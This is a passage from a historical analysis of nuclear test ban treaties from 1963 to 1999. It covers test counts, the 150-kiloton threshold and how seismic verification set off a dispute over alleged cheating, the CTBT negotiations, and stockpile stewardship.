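The treaty avoided the problem of detecting underground tests by leaving them out. Eisenhower had proposed a ban confined to the atmosphere in April 1959, and Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed one again in September 1961, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. Some of the idea's American supporters had never wanted a complete ban. Teller sought an exemption for underground tests before the moratorium began, and John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, pressed for the same exemption in January 1959. Macmillan objected that spring that allowing any tests would leave a loophole for countries without the bomb. Although the detection problem was real, the exemption also gave the weapons laboratories much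 of what they had asked for.

### The agreement and its price

Khrushchev rejected any such limited agreement until the late spring of 1963. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 had increased both sides' interest in a treaty, and in June 1963 Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech that Khrushchev praised warmly. American, British and Soviet negotiators then met in Moscow and finished the treaty in only twelve days, on 25 July. Their governments signed it on 5 August.

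The treaty allows an underground explosion only if the radioactive debris stays within the territory of the state that carries it out. It does not limit the yield, number or purpose of underground tests. The Nuclear Museum's *Limited or Partial Test Ban Treaty (LTBT/PTBT)* (2016) quotes the original signatories as seeking "an end to the contamination of man's environment by radioactive substances". According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 125 countries are now parties.

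Kennedy still needed two-thirds of the Senate, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff could probably have defeated the treaty by testifying against it. In April 1963 they had argued that the United States could keep its superiority only through "an energetic test program in all environments". They agreed to support the treaty on four conditions, or safeguards, which the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* lists:

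- an aggressive programme of underground tests
- laboratories and research programmes good enough to attract and keep scientists
- the ability to resume atmospheric testing promptly
- better means of monitoring other countries' tests

Kennedy accepted them and reassured the leaders of both parties in his *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (1963). The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19. Kennedy had promised vigorous underground testing to obtain the treaty. The American government was therefore committed from the start to continuing most of what a comprehensive ban would have stopped.

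### Test counts before and after

The American figures below come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests, July 1945 through September 1992* (2015) and leave out joint tests with Britain. The Soviet figures come from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, whose Soviet total matches the one the Russian government published in 1996.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
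|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 |
| 1963 | 43 | 0 |
| 1964 | 45 | 9 |
| 1965 | 38 | 14 |
| 1966 | 48 | 18 |
| 1967 | 42 | 17 |
| 1968 | 56 | 17 |

The treaty's apparent effect on the number of tests depends on which years are compared. The Soviet Union averaged 15 tests a year from 1964 to 1968, the same as in the five years up to the moratorium, 1954 to 1958. It averaged 69 a year in 1961 and 1962, but those years were exceptional because both countries were making up for almost three years without tests. The American average rose from about 30 a year in 1954–1958 to about 46 in 1964–1968. About two-thirds of all American tests, and a slightly larger share of Soviet ones, took place after 1963.

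Soviet testing probably recovered slowly because the Soviet Union had little experience underground. The official totals imply that it had carried out only two underground tests by the end of 1962, compared with nearly 90 by the United States. Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues report in *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya* that atmospheric testing at Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic site of the largest Soviet explosions, ended in 1962 and underground testing began there in 1964. The later Soviet figures overstate weapons work somewhat, because from 1965 to 1988 the Soviet Union also set off 124 nuclear explosions for civil purposes, such as making underground storage cavities and putting out fires at gas wells.

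### Warheads developed underground

At this rate of testing, both countries could keep developing new warheads. Each new American model took an average of six explosions, according to Garwin, so 46 tests a year were enough for several models even if many of the tests had other purposes.

The most important new warheads were compact thermonuclear ones for missiles that carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. The United States deployed the first such missiles, Minuteman III on land and Poseidon in submarines, in 1970 and 1971, and the Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s. Each side could now multiply its warheads without building more missiles. American designers also used underground tests to develop warheads for missile defence and "neutron" weapons, which produce more radiation and less blast than ordinary warheads of the same yield.

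Underground testing suited this work because compact warheads have modest yields. Norris and Cochran found in *Nuclear Weapons Tests and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* that 453 of the 715 Soviet tests had yields below 20 kilotons, a share similar to that of American and French tests. They inferred that many, perhaps most, of these smaller tests were of the fission stage of a two-stage weapon.

The treaty may also have come too late to stop multiple-warhead missiles. According to Thorn and Westervelt, the key tests behind the technology took place before the moratorium began in October 1958. Underground testing then allowed engineers to turn known principles into warheads that the armed forces would trust. If they are right, a complete ban in 1963 could still have prevented particular warhead models, but not the basic advance behind them.

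Kennedy used a similar point to argue for the treaty. A government study had found that American and Soviet tests since 1959 had not substantially altered the strategic balance, so he thought the United States could safely accept limits. This reassured senators who feared a loss of American strength, but it also gave them little reason to expect that ending the same kind of tests would change the balance much.

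### What the treaty did restrain

The treaty had a much clearer effect on very large explosions. On 30 October 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons over Novaya Zemlya. It was the largest test in history, though well below the bomb's full design yield. Norris and Cochran estimate that 77 percent of the energy from all Soviet tests came from those in 1961 and 1962. The average yield of Soviet tests fell from about 1.1 megatons up to the end of 1962 to under 80 kilotons afterwards.

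Part of that drop would have happened anyway. The Soviet Union never deployed the 50-megaton bomb, and as missiles became more accurate, armed forces had less use for enormous warheads. The ban on atmospheric testing also did not cap yields at a particular figure. In 1971 the United States exploded a warhead of nearly five megatons under Amchitka, an island off Alaska. But a test of that size needed a very deep shaft and a remote site, and testing a 50-megaton bomb underground would have been very difficult, with a serious risk of releasing debris.

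The treaty also ended experiments that depended on the atmosphere or space. Before 1963, military researchers could explode a weapon above ships or equipment and measure the damage. Afterwards they could still expose components to radiation in tunnels, but they could no longer reproduce a blast over open ground or a large explosion at high altitude.

This mattered most for missile defence. The systems of the 1960s used nuclear warheads to destroy incoming ones, so their designers had to know whether the first defensive explosions would blind their own radars to the next attackers. The Soviet Union carried out five tests in 1961 and 1962 that were probably connected with missile defence, four of them in space and three during the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States ran a high-altitude test series over the Pacific in 1962. The treaty closed off this research into how a defence would perform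 in a nuclear war, but both countries could still develop the warheads themselves, and the Amchitka explosion was a test of one.

### France, China and the spread of the bomb

Kennedy had also hoped that a treaty would slow the spread of nuclear weapons. In March 1963 he warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. China worried him most. His government considered military action against the Chinese nuclear programme and told Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator in Moscow, to explore whether the Soviet Union might cooperate. Khrushchev did not respond to Harriman's hints and predicted that China would become more restrained once it had the bomb. Ray Cline of the CIA had already doubted that Soviet leaders had enough influence to change China's plans.

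China and France regarded the treaty as superpower hypocrisy and refused to sign. China tested its first fission bomb in October 1964, fourteen months after the signing, and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967. The Arms Control Association counts only five Chinese tests before the hydrogen bomb. France had tested its first fission bomb in 1960 and exploded a hydrogen bomb in August 1968, after more than 25 earlier tests. Both countries tested their hydrogen bombs in the atmosphere. France carried out 50 atmospheric tests in all, the last in the mid-1970s, and China carried out 23, the last in 1980.

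The treaty thus failed to stop either of the two countries closest to a hydrogen bomb. France's long delay can't be credited to the treaty, because France had accepted no limit on its testing. China showed how quickly a determined state could move from fission to thermonuclear weapons once others had proved that they worked. Such a state still had to test repeatedly, and other countries could detect the tests, but detection had no effect on a government that hadn't promised to stop.

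There is little evidence that the treaty kept any particular country from acquiring nuclear weapons, though it probably raised the cost of a first test and made open testing less respectable. Kennedy's prediction of 15 to 25 nuclear powers was far too high, and supporters can point to the many countries that signed. But most of those countries had no weapons programme to give up, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 addressed the spread of nuclear weapons much more directly. A signatory that wanted a bomb could also test it underground, as India did in 1974. Some of Kennedy's advisers had seen this weakness but thought the treaty "was worth a try".

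### An environmental measure or a partial brake

Many historians judge the treaty a success for public health that left the arms race largely untouched. Burr and Montford credit it with ending atmospheric testing by the superpowers, but argue that it "facilitated superpower nuclear arms development by making underground nuclear tests a routine event". The environmental success was incomplete because American and Soviet underground tests sometimes released radioactive gas and particles that crossed international borders, as documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show. The treaty prohibited such releases, but the two governments mostly avoided criticising each other for them in public.

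The opposing view is that the treaty partly slowed weapons development and was a first step. The evidence that it slowed development is good for very large weapons and missile defence research, but weak for compact warheads, which mattered more to the arms race that followed. The earlier moratorium had stopped American and Soviet test explosions of every size for almost three years, but either side could end it at any time, and the Soviet Union did. The 1963 treaty prohibited much less, but the superpowers never returned to atmospheric testing.

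The treaty showed that the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to limit testing, and treaties in 1974 and 1996 extended those limits. But it also weakened the pressure to go further. Fallout had given ordinary people a personal reason to oppose testing, and once most of the fallout stopped, governments could keep testing underground with much less protest. The next agreement took eleven years and still allowed underground testing.

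## The 150-kiloton limit of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. It allows underground weapon tests of up to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and sets no fixed limit on their number.

The treaty was a compromise. By 1974 the Soviet Union was publicly calling for a complete ban. The United States resisted because it doubted it could verify one and worried about the reliability of its stockpile. In March, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed in principle to ban tests above a yield they would set later. Edward Ifft, in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, recalls that India's first nuclear explosion in May made the matter more urgent. Ifft was deputy head of the American delegation, which had flown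 to Moscow a few days before the explosion for what Washington called "technical discussions".

### How the leaders chose the number

The negotiators finished the text in a few weeks but left the yield limit blank. In *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat at the talks, writes that the Soviet weapons ministry and armed forces wanted a sliding scale that would have allowed one or two explosions above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on down. Soviet diplomats realised that this would need stricter monitoring than their government would accept, and they thought a test ban that permitted megaton tests would be hard to defend.

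The US Department of Defense and Atomic Energy Commission's *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (1974) proposed a limit of seismic magnitude 5.8. Instruments record magnitude directly, so this would have avoided years of argument about how to convert it into yield. But the same magnitude can correspond to very different yields at different test sites, so the limit would have allowed one country to test more powerful weapons than the other. Nixon accepted a limit based on yield, provided that the Soviet Union supplied geological information and tested only at specified sites. His instructions, which Kissinger (1974) sent out in *National Security Decision Memorandum 256*, also required a threshold of at least 100 kilotons.

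Nixon's advisers discussed the threshold again that June, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*. Fred Iklé, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, warned that the treaty's advantages would vanish as the threshold rose, until people saw it as "no limit at all". Defense Secretary James Schlesinger agreed. He thought the difference between 75 and 150 kilotons would not matter much to the United States, and that a lower figure might even help it.

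William Hyland, a former aide to Kissinger, told Timerbaev how the leaders reached 150 kilotons, and Timerbaev wrote it in his diary ten years later. In Hyland's account, the American military wanted 600 kilotons, which Kissinger thought was far too high. He and Gromyko agreed on 200, but Kissinger then had second thoughts and persuaded Nixon to ask for 150. Brezhnev accepted. Gromyko kept arguing for 200 until Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, told him to sit down and listen. The story is second-hand, but the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the summit confirms that the American side proposed a single threshold of 150 kilotons. Neither account gives a technical reason for choosing 150.

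The leaders also gave their weapons laboratories time to test large weapons before the limit took effect. Nixon had insisted that the limit start no earlier than January 1976, and had ordered a test programme to complete "all essential testing" above 100 kilotons by then. The treaty set the date at 31 March 1976, almost 21 months after the signing. Ifft counts at least 24 Soviet tests above 150 kilotons between 1972 and 1976, three of them between 1.5 and 10 megatons. He also counts at least 13 American tests, though the American figure includes the Amchitka explosion of 1971.

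By then neither country had much need for very large tests. Timerbaev writes that both had essentially finished their highest-yield warheads by the early 1970s, including those for multiple-warhead missiles. Large explosions in Nevada were also shaking buildings in Las Vegas. Ifft calls the limit "a real constraint", and the number of large tests before 1976 partly supports him. But the two governments had chosen a limit they could accept without giving up much, and had delayed it until it was even easier to accept.

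### The treaty on peaceful explosions

The Soviet Union was still using nuclear explosions for civil engineering and was considering a canal to carry water from its northern rivers towards Central Asia. A nuclear device for digging a canal is essentially the same as a weapon. If the limit had not covered such projects, either government could have tested a large warhead and claimed that the explosion was for excavation.

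With the summit approaching, Ifft, a colleague and Timerbaev agreed late one night to recommend a separate treaty on peaceful explosions, though none had instructions to do so. Their governments approved. In September 1974, *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* (Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, 1974) reported a fairly solid consensus among American officials against any peaceful explosion above 150 kilotons. It also reported that many members of Congress opposed the weapons treaty, largely because they saw peaceful explosions as a serious loophole.

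The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, signed in May 1976 after 18 months of talks, limits each explosion to 150 kilotons. It allows a group of explosions to total up to 1.5 megatons, provided that observers from the other country can confirm that no single one exceeds the limit. The negotiators also avoided having to judge a government's intentions. Each side declared its weapon test sites, and any explosion inside them counted as a weapon test, whatever its purpose, while any explosion elsewhere counted as peaceful.

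The Soviet Union accepted foreign observers at some nuclear explosions on its territory, 13 years after disagreement over inspections helped prevent a complete ban. The observers could not examine the explosive device or ask how it worked. They had little to do, because both countries lost interest in very large civil projects.

### Designing warheads below the limit

Neither treaty reduced the number of tests or prevented new types of warhead, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress. Many modern warheads have yields below 150 kilotons, so designers could test them at full yield. For a larger two-stage weapon, they could test the fission stage separately, since it releases only a small part of the total energy. They could also test the whole weapon, modified to give a lower yield, then calculate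 how the full-yield version would perform.

In the 1980s the United States developed the W88 warhead for its Trident submarine missiles, with a yield usually given as about 475 kilotons. The 150-kiloton limit already ruled out a test at full yield, but the navy accepted the warhead. American designers could trust their calculations of full-yield performance because they had decades of results from large explosions to compare them with.

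The limit did make it harder to show that a large weapon worked. The Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, an official account from 1976, noted that neither country could now test a new or existing weapon beyond "the fractional-megaton range". Designers who wanted a large warhead had reason to stay close to designs already tested at full yield. They could also no longer explode an old high-yield weapon from the stockpile to see whether it still worked.

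### From seismic magnitude to yield

To check the limit, each country had to estimate the other's yields from seismic waves recorded thousands of kilometres away. American seismologists relied mainly on P waves, which are compression waves that travel through the Earth's interior. They calculated the magnitude from the formula

magnitude = log(A/T) + B

where A is the height of the wave on the recording, converted into ground movement in nanometres, T is the duration of one cycle in seconds, and B corrects for distance. The logarithm is to base 10, so a wave with ten times the amplitude and the same period has a magnitude one unit higher. Seismologists averaged the results from many stations and converted the average into kilotons with a curve fitted to explosions of known yield.

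A small error in magnitude becomes a large error in yield. The American government classified the constants in its P-wave curve, but the Office of Technology Assessment published one for Lg waves, which travel near the surface. For explosions in water-saturated rock such as that in Nevada, with Y as the yield in kilotons, it is

magnitude = 3.943 + 1.124 log Y − 0.0829 (log Y)²

A 150-kiloton explosion has a log Y of 2.176, which gives a magnitude of 5.996. If seismologists measure the magnitude 0.1 too high, at 6.096, the equation gives a log Y of 2.309, or about 204 kilotons. An explosion exactly at the limit would then appear to exceed it by more than a third. If they measure the magnitude 0.1 too low, the same explosion would appear to be only about 110 kilotons. Measurements at individual stations typically varied by 0.1 to 0.15 even after corrections for local geology, so seismologists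 needed to average many of them.

Averaging could not remove an error that affected every station in the same direction. American seismologists had drawn their curve mainly from tests in Nevada, where the rock deep below the test site is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of the energy in P waves. The main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, is on old, cold, solid rock that transmits P waves well. A Soviet explosion therefore produced larger P waves at distant stations than an American explosion of the same yield, and anyone who applied the Nevada curve without a correction would greatly overestimate the Soviet yield.

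Seismologists found evidence of this bias by comparing P waves with surface waves, which largely avoid the hot rock. For explosions with surface waves of equal size, the P-wave magnitude was about 0.3 to 0.4 higher at the Soviet site. Lynn Sykes, a Columbia University geophysicist who had served on the American delegation in 1974, used a correction of 0.35. If the classified P-wave curve was about as steep as the published Lg curve, omitting that correction would make a 150-kiloton Soviet test look like one of more than 450 kilotons.

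### The accusation of cheating

The negotiators had foreseen much of this difficulty. The treaty's protocol required each side to give the other data on the geology of its test sites and the yields of past explosions there, which would have helped seismologists correct their curves. But the two governments would exchange this information only when they ratified the treaty. The US Senate did not approve it, and in 1976 each government announced that it would observe the limit in the meantime. Neither then had the information they had agreed they needed to check the other's compliance.

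Charges of Soviet cheating soon appeared, often leaked to conservative newspaper columnists. Some Soviet tests produced markedly larger P-wave magnitudes than American tests of 150 kilotons. The largest explosions in Kazakhstan also grew about two years after the limit took effect. Critics inferred that the Soviet Union had first tested up to the limit and then exceeded it. In March 1984, the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* treated Soviet violations as established. President Reagan's March 1987 report to Congress was more cautious, calling a number of tests a "likely violation".

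The critics' argument about timing was weak. The largest tests in Kazakhstan had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty, and the Soviet Union may have moved its bigger tests there from Novaya Zemlya. The argument from magnitude depended on the size of the correction for geology. Government panels of seismologists repeatedly recommended a larger correction, and officials increased it several times. British seismologists had been producing lower estimates of Soviet yields, which the Americans eventually accepted as more accurate.

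Even with a good correction, random errors would put some estimates above 150 kilotons, and should put about half of them there if a country tests repeatedly at exactly the limit. By 1988, depending on the method, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had a best estimate above 150 kilotons. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed the limit. Sykes and his colleagues calculated yields for the six largest explosions in eastern Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. From P waves alone, the estimates ranged from 140 to 176 kilotons and averaged 153. Adding surface-wave data, which they had for two of the six, lowered the average to 150.

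The laboratory at Livermore also concluded from a statistical study that the Soviet Union appeared to be observing the limit. This was strong evidence against a pattern of large violations, but it could not show that every test had complied. Designers could not predict yields exactly, and the two governments had agreed in advance not to count "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" as violations. Ifft wrote long afterwards that nobody outside the Soviet Union knew whether it had ever exceeded the limit, and that the United States might have done so by accident.

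The correction was also open to challenge. Sykes and his colleagues had chosen 0.35 because it made their P-wave results agree with their surface-wave results. Nobody outside the Soviet Union had measured the yield of an explosion in Kazakhstan on site and checked the correction against it.

### The Joint Verification Experiment and ratification

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, stopped Soviet tests for 19 months and pressed for a complete ban. Reagan would not agree to one while the United States relied on nuclear deterrence. In 1986 he offered instead to negotiate further limits step by step once the two countries had solved the verification problems in the existing treaties, and Gorbachev accepted.

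The Reagan administration wanted to measure Soviet tests on site with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole drilled about ten metres from the one that holds the nuclear device. The expanding shock wave crushes the cable, and instruments at the surface record how quickly the cable shortens. A more powerful explosion drives a faster shock wave, so the speed indicates the yield. For tests above 50 kilotons, officials expected the estimate to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true yield.

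The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that once seismologists had calibrated the Soviet test site with a few explosions of known yield, they could estimate yields just as accurately without sending people and equipment to every large test. Calibration would also help them re-examine past Soviet tests, and the office took the Soviet Union's willingness to allow it as a sign that the country had little to hide.

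In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at the American test site in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured one at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification*, used calibration curves from earlier work to estimate the Kazakhstan explosion at 113 kilotons. Without a correction for geology, and with the same assumption about the curve as before, their estimate would have exceeded 300 kilotons.

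Both governments were satisfied with the experiment and agreed on new protocols in June 1990. These allowed each side to use CORRTEX at any test above 50 kilotons, to inspect sites for tests above 35 kilotons, and to record certain tests from three seismic stations in the other's country. The two treaties entered into force on 11 December 1990, when the accusations mattered much less politically. Soviet and then Russian teams monitored two American tests before the United States stopped testing in 1992. The Americans never monitored a Soviet test under the new protocols, because Gorbachev declared another moratorium in 1991.

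### The case for a much lower threshold

The treaties had few supporters in the United States. People who wanted to continue testing feared that the treaties would lead to a complete ban, while many advocates of arms control thought they would delay one. Events in Congress gave the arms control advocates some reason for concern. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted 234 to 155 to cut off money for tests above one kiloton if the Soviet Union observed the same limit and accepted American monitoring. Supporters dropped the measure after the administration agreed to send the two treaties to the Senate. The House passed a similar measure in 1987.

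A one-kiloton limit would have restricted designers much more than the 150-kiloton limit did. Even a 20-kiloton limit would have allowed much of the work on fission stages, since most of the Soviet tests that Norris and Cochran counted were below 20 kilotons. A limit of a few kilotons would have prevented full-yield tests of many fission stages too, so designers would have lacked much of the evidence they needed for a new two-stage weapon.

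Verification was the main technical objection. The Office of Technology Assessment judged in 1988 that monitoring would become harder as the limit fell:

| Yield of the test | Prospects for monitoring |
|---|---|
| Above 10 kilotons | High confidence, even from stations outside the Soviet Union |
| From 1–2 to 10 kilotons | Possible with seismic stations inside the country and strict rules on testing and on large chemical explosions; most experts thought a limit of about 5 kilotons workable |
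| Below 1–2 kilotons | No convincing evidence that seismologists could reliably identify muffled explosions |

Seismologists could already detect very small explosions. A station in Norway had clearly recorded a quarter-kiloton Soviet test from 3,800 kilometres away. Seismologists were less sure that they could recognise a test that a government had muffled in a large cavity or disguised as mining. A cheating government could not know in advance whether random error would hide a particular test. Designing a new warhead usually took several tests, and each further test would raise the chance that at least one looked like a clear violation.

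The study suggested a compromise for governments that wanted a tighter limit. They could start at 10 kilotons, which they could already verify, but build a monitoring network designed to verify a limit of 1 or 2 kilotons. They could then lower the limit as they gained experience with the network. The United States and the Soviet Union never tried this, and 150 kilotons remained the legal limit until both had stopped testing.

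## The 1996 comprehensive ban and the established nuclear powers

The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test in October 1990, Britain in November 1991 and the United States in September 1992, though no treaty required them to stop. A protest movement in Kazakhstan had pressed the Soviet government to close its main test site, and in October 1991 Moscow announced a one-year moratorium, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*. The French atomic energy commission (CEA, 2026) recounts that France, the United States and Britain followed within about a year.

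In Washington, the pressure came from Congress, which attached a nine-month moratorium to a large spending bill and told the president to plan for a complete ban by the end of September 1996. President George H. W. Bush objected but signed the bill. He then lost the election to Bill Clinton, who extended the moratorium and agreed to negotiate.

Talks on a comprehensive test ban began in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. States without nuclear weapons had some leverage, because in 1995 they had to decide how long to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by that treaty (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) won a permanent extension partly by supporting a test ban. India blocked consensus on the final text of the ban, so Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which approved it by 158 votes to 3. All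 five powers signed the ban on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature.

### The zero-yield rule

Each party to the treaty promises not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The treaty makes no exception for small explosions, though four of the five powers had wanted one. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, recorded the limits they favoured. The table lists those limits alongside the National Academy of Sciences' 2002 estimates, reproduced by the Arms Control Association, of what a country with long testing experience could achieve at each yield.

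| Yield of the test | What an experienced nuclear power could achieve | Limit sought in this range |
|---|---|---|
| No self-sustaining chain reaction | Limited insights relevant to boosted designs | Allowed under the treaty |
| Under 0.1 tons | Safety checks; proof of a simple fission design yielding about 10 tons | United States, 1.8 kg; Britain, 40–50 kg |
| 0.1 to 10 tons | Proof of a simple fission design yielding about 100 tons | Russia, up to 10 tons |
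| 10 tons to 1–2 kilotons | Proof tests of compact weapons; partial development of primaries for hydrogen bombs | France, reportedly 100–300 tons |
| 1–2 to 20 kilotons | Full testing of some primaries and low-yield hydrogen bombs | None |
| Above 20 kilotons | Full testing of new boosted and thermonuclear designs | None |

China officially opposed any threshold. The Acronym Institute explains that China feared it lacked the technology to learn from very small tests. Many delegations suspected that American designers could learn a good deal from a test of 1.8 kilograms. Garwin thought such tests had no value for new designs, and the Academy's estimates mostly support him. The French limit would have weakened the ban more, because a few hundred tons is enough for some work on the primary of a hydrogen bomb.

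On 3 August 1995 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, reported that hydronuclear tests would add little to confidence in the stockpile. To hold the yield down, engineers would have to change a weapon so much that the test would reveal little about the unmodified weapon. France announced its support for a complete ban a week later, and Clinton did the same the next day. Britain and Russia eventually agreed.

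China insisted longer on allowing peaceful nuclear explosions. It dropped this demand in return for a clause that lets a later conference reconsider them, but only by consensus, according to the American government's legal commentary on *Article I*.

The negotiators never defined a nuclear explosion. The United States thought a definition unnecessary and likely to cause trouble. In practice the main powers drew the line at a self-sustaining chain reaction, which allows subcritical experiments but not hydronuclear ones. They also rejected a ban on preparing to test, partly because the United States wanted to be able to resume.

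The treaty provides for an International Monitoring System of 321 stations and 16 laboratories to verify compliance. The stations monitor the ground, oceans and air for waves, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The negotiators designed the network to detect explosions of about one kiloton, but it has done considerably better than that, according to *The Case for U.S. Ratification of the CTBT* (2009). Inspectors can visit a suspicious site only after the treaty enters into force, which requires 44 named states to ratify it.

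### A ban on explosions or on new weapons

In the treaty's preamble, the parties recognise that stopping nuclear explosions will have the effect of "ending the development of advanced new types of nuclear weapons". The treaty's organisation, CTBTO, goes a little further in *Text of the Treaty*, describing the purpose as stopping the development of new nuclear weapons and preventing upgrades to existing ones.

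The Clinton administration read the same words more narrowly. Its *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* states that the ban would constrain new types of weapon but not prohibit them. The commentary on Article I lists the design, development and production of nuclear weapons among the permitted activities.

The text supports the American reading. The preamble contains a prediction about what will happen when explosions stop, but the binding promises concern only the explosions. A government can design a new warhead on a computer, build it and put it on a missile without breaking any of those promises. The treaty limits sophistication by depriving designers of evidence from test explosions, so its effect depends on how well they can manage without that evidence.

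### The last French and Chinese tests

Two of the five powers, China and France, carried out further tests before they signed. China had never joined the moratorium, and it tested seven times between October 1993 and July 1996. One of those tests came three days after the conference that extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty. UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business*, a history of the negotiations, treats the Chinese and French tests of 1995 as part of the conference's aftermath. China held its last test on 29 July 1996 and began a moratorium the next day.

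The Chinese government has not explained the purpose of the test series. Foreign analysts generally believe it was completing smaller and lighter thermonuclear warheads for a new generation of mobile and submarine missiles, and perhaps making them safer. They infer this largely from the missiles China was developing at the time, so it is a reasonable guess about why China tested but weak evidence of what the tests achieved.

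France was more open. In June 1995 its new president, Jacques Chirac, ended the French moratorium and announced up to eight tests in the Pacific. Protests followed around the world, and France carried out six of the tests, the last on 27 January 1996.

The French tests had three purposes. They completed the qualification of the TN75, a submarine-missile warhead that was about to enter service. They tried out a "robust" design, meaning one whose performance would change little if materials or manufacturing varied slightly. They also gave French scientists new measurements for checking their computer simulations, as France prepared to certify warheads without further explosions.

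The United States could have done something similar, because the 1992 law allowed a limited number of tests after the first nine months. Clinton didn't conduct any. But the United States had already conducted more than 1,000 tests, whereas France finished with 210 and China with 45.

### What replaced testing

In 1963 Kennedy promised the Senate vigorous underground testing in return for its support. Clinton could not offer that, so in 1995 he promised well-funded laboratories. The Congressional Research Service lists his six safeguards. The first was stockpile stewardship, the programme that maintains American warheads without nuclear explosions. The last was an understanding that the president would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if officials could no longer certify an important type of warhead.

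Stewardship starts with inspection. In the 1990s technicians took apart 11 warheads of each type every year, X-rayed them and tested their components. Garwin explains that this number gives roughly a 70 percent chance of finding a flaw that affects one warhead in ten. If *p* is the share of warheads with the flaw and *n* the number inspected, the chance of finding at least one flawed warhead is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

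If one warhead in ten has a flaw, examining 11 warheads a year gives a 69 percent chance of finding it in the first year and a 90 percent chance within two years. Rare flaws are much harder to find this way. If only one warhead in a hundred has the flaw, the chance is about 10 percent in the first year and about 67 percent after ten years.

When inspectors find a problem, or expect one, engineers replace the part. Some parts, such as the containers of tritium, have always needed regular replacement. Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen used in boosting, and half of it decays every 12.3 years. Garwin expected every component to need replacing eventually under a permanent ban. He thought a country could safely do this on a fixed timetable, provided that managers stopped anyone from "improving" the parts that nobody could test. He considered casting plutonium instead of rolling it, for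 example, a needless risk. The United States also had difficulty replacing plutonium cores, because its only factory for them had stopped production in 1989. Los Alamos later made small numbers, but the country is still rebuilding the capacity to make them in quantity.

Experiments supply some of the evidence that nuclear tests once did. In a hydrodynamic test, engineers set off the high explosive around a mock core of inert metal and photograph the core with powerful X-ray flashes as it collapses. A machine at Los Alamos takes these pictures from two directions, which helps show whether the implosion is symmetrical.

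Inert metal does not behave exactly like plutonium, so scientists also carry out subcritical experiments, which use too little plutonium to sustain a chain reaction. A plutonium nucleus releases about three neutrons when it splits, and a chain reaction sustains itself only if at least one of them, on average, splits another nucleus. Subcritical experiments let scientists study how plutonium moves and breaks up under high explosive. The United States carried out its first two in Nevada in 1997. The detectors could have registered fission energy equal to that from less than a milligram of high explosive, and they registered none.

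Large lasers allow scientists to study fusion in the laboratory. At the National Ignition Facility in California, 192 beams compress a pellet of fusion fuel a few millimetres across. In December 2022 a pellet released 3.15 megajoules of energy, more than the 2.05 megajoules that the laser had delivered. The energy released was equivalent to about three-quarters of a kilogram of high explosive, or about 40% of the 1.8 kilograms that the United States had once wanted to allow for weapon tests. The American government considers such experiments legal because the pellets are tiny and a vessel contains the energy. Garwin thought that only part of the laser's work was directly useful for maintaining warheads, and that much of its value was in keeping weapon scientists skilled in case testing returned.

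Computer simulation connects the results of these experiments. A warhead is normally symmetrical around one axis, like an American football, so designers can calculate its behaviour in two dimensions. Corrosion or warping on one side destroys the symmetry, and the calculation then needs three dimensions. With a thousand points along each axis, the number of points rises from a million to a billion. Much of the demand for supercomputers therefore came from having to judge whether an ageing warhead with a flaw would still work. The same computers can help with new designs, but a simulation is only as reliable as the test data behind it.

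The stewardship programme was expected to cost about $4.5 billion a year in the late 1990s. By 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service, Congress was providing $8.8 billion for weapons activities, and by 2024 more than $19 billion, though the recent totals include money for rebuilding factories. The United States has spent heavily to preserve its ability to design and build warheads, which a ban might otherwise have eroded.

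### The Senate's rejection in 1999

Stewardship was only a few years old when the Senate voted on the treaty in October 1999. Ratification needed 67 votes, but the treaty received 48, with 51 against.

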